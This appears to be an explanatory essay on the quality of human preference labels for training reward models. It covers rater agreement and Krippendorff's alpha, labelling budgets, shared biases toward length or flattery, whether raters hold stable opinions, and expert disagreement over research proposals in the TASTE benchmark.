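If A is the rate at which two raters agree, (1 − 2ε)² equals 2A − 1. When each side wins half the time, this quantity is also Krippendorff's alpha, so a label's value for training is roughly proportional to alpha. If alpha rose from 0.24 to 0.30, a developer would need a fifth fewer labels.

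This makes it possible to compare a better format with extra raters. When Song and colleagues' translators chose between two Chinese-to-English translations instead of marking errors in one at a time, alpha rose slightly, which was equivalent to collecting about 9% more labels. Choosing also cost a third less, so it was still the better value. Marking errors in two German translations side by side was equivalent to collecting about 53% more labels. For the lawyers who judged legal documents, one preference was worth about 16 rubric scores. That figure is very uncertain because the rubric scores were right barely more often than chance. The translation figures are rough because the verdicts included ties.

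For training, money is usually better spent on labeling more pairs than on adding raters per pair. With an error rate of 30%, three raters who vote on one pair are right 78% of the time, and the resulting label is worth about 0.32 error-free labels. If each rater judges a different pair instead, their three labels are worth 0.48 in total. The raters still need to share enough pairs to identify careless ones. For a test set, where each label needs to be right, several raters per pair make more sense.

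Some results with real datasets fit the idea that label quality matters. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work in which 70-billion-parameter reward models trained on three older human-labelled datasets got no more than 60% of a difficult set of comparisons right, against 50% for guessing. The same kind of model trained on the more carefully labelled HelpSteer2 got over 80%. The datasets also differ in their prompts and answers, so cleaner labels may explain only part of the gain. But in Kreutzer and colleagues' translation experiment, keeping only the most consistent students' ratings did not improve the final system.

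The calculation also assumes that errors are random. If raters tend to make the same mistake, more data only reinforce it in the reward model.

### When raters share a bias

Suppose 40% of the variance in a rater's labels comes from the quality of the answers, 30% from a shared preference for long answers, and 30% from random error, and that length is unrelated to quality. Because the raters agree about length as well as quality, one rater's reliability is 0.70, and the average of five raters has a reliability of 0.92. But averaging five raters raises the labels' correlation with quality only from 0.63 to 0.73, and even an unlimited number of raters couldn't raise it above 0.76.

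Whitfill and Slocum cite several studies in which answers scored higher on preference-based measures for being long, polished or flattering, sometimes even when they contained factual errors. Raters who don't check the facts could also reward a confident tone. The bias towards length isn't universal. In Bansal and colleagues' data, preferred and rejected answers both averaged 49.5 words. Those answers were short, though, and length may impress raters more when answers run to several paragraphs.

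After training, the answers from Wang and colleagues' best chatbot grew from 1,729 characters to about 2,200. Its score on AlpacaEval, a test that corrects for length, also rose from 38.1 to 57.6, so length alone doesn't explain the improvement. However, the judge was a language model with its own biases.

A developer can test for a shared bias by changing one irrelevant feature of an answer, for example by padding it with repetition. One group of raters compares the original with an anchor, and another group compares the padded version with the same anchor. No rater sees both versions, so none can spot the padding by comparing them. If the original beats the anchor 50% of the time and the padded version beats it 60% of the time, about 390 comparisons of each version would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The same test works for a more confident tone, better formatting or flattery,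 as long as the edits don't change the content.

### Do raters have a preference to report?

Raters who share a bias at least have an opinion, but Ghafouri and colleagues doubt that raters always do. They distinguish four kinds of label. Some have no opinion behind them, and some reflect an opinion that the rater formed on the spot. Others are a product of the interface, for instance when raters misunderstand the question, and others reflect a genuine preference that would show up again under other conditions.

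These kinds of label need different remedies. A developer can exclude or downweight labels that don't reflect an opinion, and rewrite a question that raters misunderstand. Preferences formed on the spot may still be useful, unless they depend on something the model shouldn't learn, such as which answer came first. For example, if someone would choose A in 75% of contexts, a reward model can treat that as a weak preference for A. To tell these cases apart, Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating some items later, rewording some questions and randomising the order of the answers.

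They accept that raters probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better. They are mainly concerned with questions about values, such as whether an answer is harmful, politically neutral or emotionally supportive. For the blue sky question, a rater who chooses a correct explanation over a false one is almost certainly reporting a real judgment, but the choice between a warm and a neutral tone may depend on the rater's mood.

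Exemplars could help raters interpret a question in the same way, but when raters have no opinion of their own, exemplars might supply one. If every exemplar of a "neutral" answer avoids taking sides, raters will probably prefer answers that do the same, and repeat that choice a week later. The labels would be stable, but they would reflect the view of whoever chose the exemplars.

### When experts judge research proposals

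*TASTE* shows how hard it is for raters to agree, let alone label correctly, when nobody knows the right answer. Four researchers scored the three proposals for each prompt, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Before the discussions, they agreed on which proposal was better only 53% of the time, about as often as they would have by guessing.

Agreement rose to 68% for preferences that researchers felt strongly confident about after a discussion. Baig and colleagues checked each preference against the pair of researchers who had not taken part in that discussion, so the rise doesn't reflect people's tendency to agree more after talking to each other. Neither strong confidence nor discussion was enough by itself, since agreement was between 42% and 59% for every other combination of the two, including strong confidence before the discussion.

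The final benchmark, a test of whether AI models can predict experts' preferences, contains 92 pairs of proposals that one strongly confident researcher scored at least two points apart. To estimate how well people would do, Baig and colleagues drew a score for each proposal at random from the other pair of researchers. The higher-scoring proposal matched the benchmark's label 77% of the time. This probably understates human agreement a little, because the two scores could come from different people with different standards. On the 50 pairs where a single other researcher scored both proposals, agreement was 83%. The best AI model matched 60% of the labels.

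The 77% comes from only 85 pairs, so its 95% confidence interval is about 68% to 86%, and wider if we account for proposals that appear in several pairs. It also applies only to pairs that one expert thought had a clear winner. An average researcher choosing between two random proposals would agree with a colleague far less often.

Recordings of the discussions show why the researchers disagreed. In 17% of disagreements, one of them had misread the proposal, and in 9%, one didn't know about relevant earlier work. More careful reading and better background information could fix many of these. But 23% came from different expectations about what would work, and 21% from different views on how to weigh importance, novelty and feasibility. Exemplars could lead researchers to weigh these criteria the same way, though not necessarily the right way, and they wouldn't show whether an untested technique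 works.

One reader of *TASTE* objected on the forum LessWrong that researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, which may be too little to form a considered opinion. More time would probably reduce misreading, but even researchers who all agree could be wrong about which project will succeed. Testing their judgment would require carrying out some of the proposals, including ones they rejected, and comparing the results with the scores they gave.
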